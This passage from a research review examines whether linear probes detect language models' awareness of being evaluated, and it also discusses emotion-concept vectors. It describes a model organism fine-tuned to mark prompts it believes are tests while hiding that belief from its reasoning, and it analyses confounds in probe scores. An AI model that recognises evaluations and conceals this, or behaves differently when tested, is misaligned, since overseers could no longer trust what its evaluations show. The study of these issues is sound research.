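Setting every s(i) to +1 gives the ordinary direction. Random signs keep the same activations but remove any consistent difference between test and ordinary use. On Manek's pairs, random-sign directions scored on average between 70% and 116% of the published scores for four models. They can score this high because the test prompts and user requests look so different, and because the score is taken from the best layer and doesn't depend on which group ranks higher.

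Noël doesn't claim that models fail to represent being tested, and the trend Chaudhary and colleagues reported survived a correction for choosing the best layer. Noël estimates that comparing models requires at least nine framings instead of one.

### A label for what the model recognised

All these experiments label a prompt by its source or its wording. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to indicate whether it had recognised a test. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that write "§" in an answer whenever they believe someone is testing them. Further training taught the model to keep using the sign but stop discussing tests in its reasoning. The sign then serves as a label for each prompt.

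Donnelly and colleagues built ten probes from the original Qwen model and measured how well they predict the sign before it appears, using the median AUROC across four collections of prompts. The probes worked best just before the reasoning. At that position, four directions from contrasting prompts scored between 0.45 and 0.56. Two of the four came from Hua and colleagues, whose 16 pairs Heidari and colleagues also used. The best probe, trained on reasoning in which the original model mentions tests, reached 0.661.

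A single high score can be misleading even with these labels. One of the two directions from Hua and colleagues reached 0.931 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. But every BBH prompt in the experiment starts with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The same direction scored only 0.427 at the first step of the reasoning.

The poor results don't prove that the probes miss evaluation awareness, because the sign is an imperfect label. It tends to appear on prompts where the original model's output identifies a test question (rank correlation 0.42), but not where the output suggests that someone is testing the model's behaviour (−0.09). The trained model adds the sign to 99.7% of MMLU questions but only 5% of HarmBench requests. The label may therefore depend largely on exam format, and a probe for suspicion about the user's intentions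 would score badly against it.

### Keeping the words and changing the meaning

The opposite approach is to keep the wording nearly constant and change what it means. In the clearest example, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed directions along which activations vary strongly in neutral text.

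Sofroniew and colleagues then gave the model sentences of the form "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain" and changed only the number, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. They measured the emotion vectors' activations at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model's reply. The colon is the same in every version, so any change there must come from the preceding text. They found that the activations varied with the dose and concluded that the vectors follow the meaning of the prompt.

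A vector that responds only to large numbers could also pass this test. A control needs the same numbers in a sentence where they are harmless, or where a larger number is good news. For example, a fear vector's activation should rise with X in "I haven't eaten for X days" and fall with X in "I have enough food for X days".

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, used a similar method and tested their vectors on new kinds of text. They built vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, from stories that share a setup but express opposite sides. When they left one of five languages out of the training stories, the vectors still separated the two sides in that language with a median AUROC of at least 0.997. A list of English words couldn't do this in Chinese, but a count of word meanings could if the model represents a word and its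 translation similarly.

Another way to test for meaning is to leave out the obvious words. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) uses 96 short scenes that convey emotions without naming them. Each emotion appears in three topics, so grief, for example, can follow a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) extends this design to 480 texts and reports that probes in six models detected whether a text was emotional with an AUROC of 1.000. The probes reached this score in early layers, where a count of words that suggest emotional events might be enough to produce it.

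The nearest equivalent for evaluation awareness is a test that Donnelly and colleagues ran on their trained model's behaviour. They added a statement to the model's instructions that the conversation was an evaluation, was not an evaluation, or was deployment. The table shows how often the model then used the sign.

| Prompts | No statement | "An evaluation" | "Not an evaluation" | "Deployment" |
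|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 98.3% |
| HarmBench | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| WildChat | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 7.6% |

Stating that the conversation is an evaluation and denying it have opposite effects, although both statements mention evaluation. On MMLU, the denial also outweighs the exam format almost completely. A probe that detects the model's situation should separate the two statements just as sharply on the same questions, while a probe that detects the vocabulary of evaluation would score them about equally.
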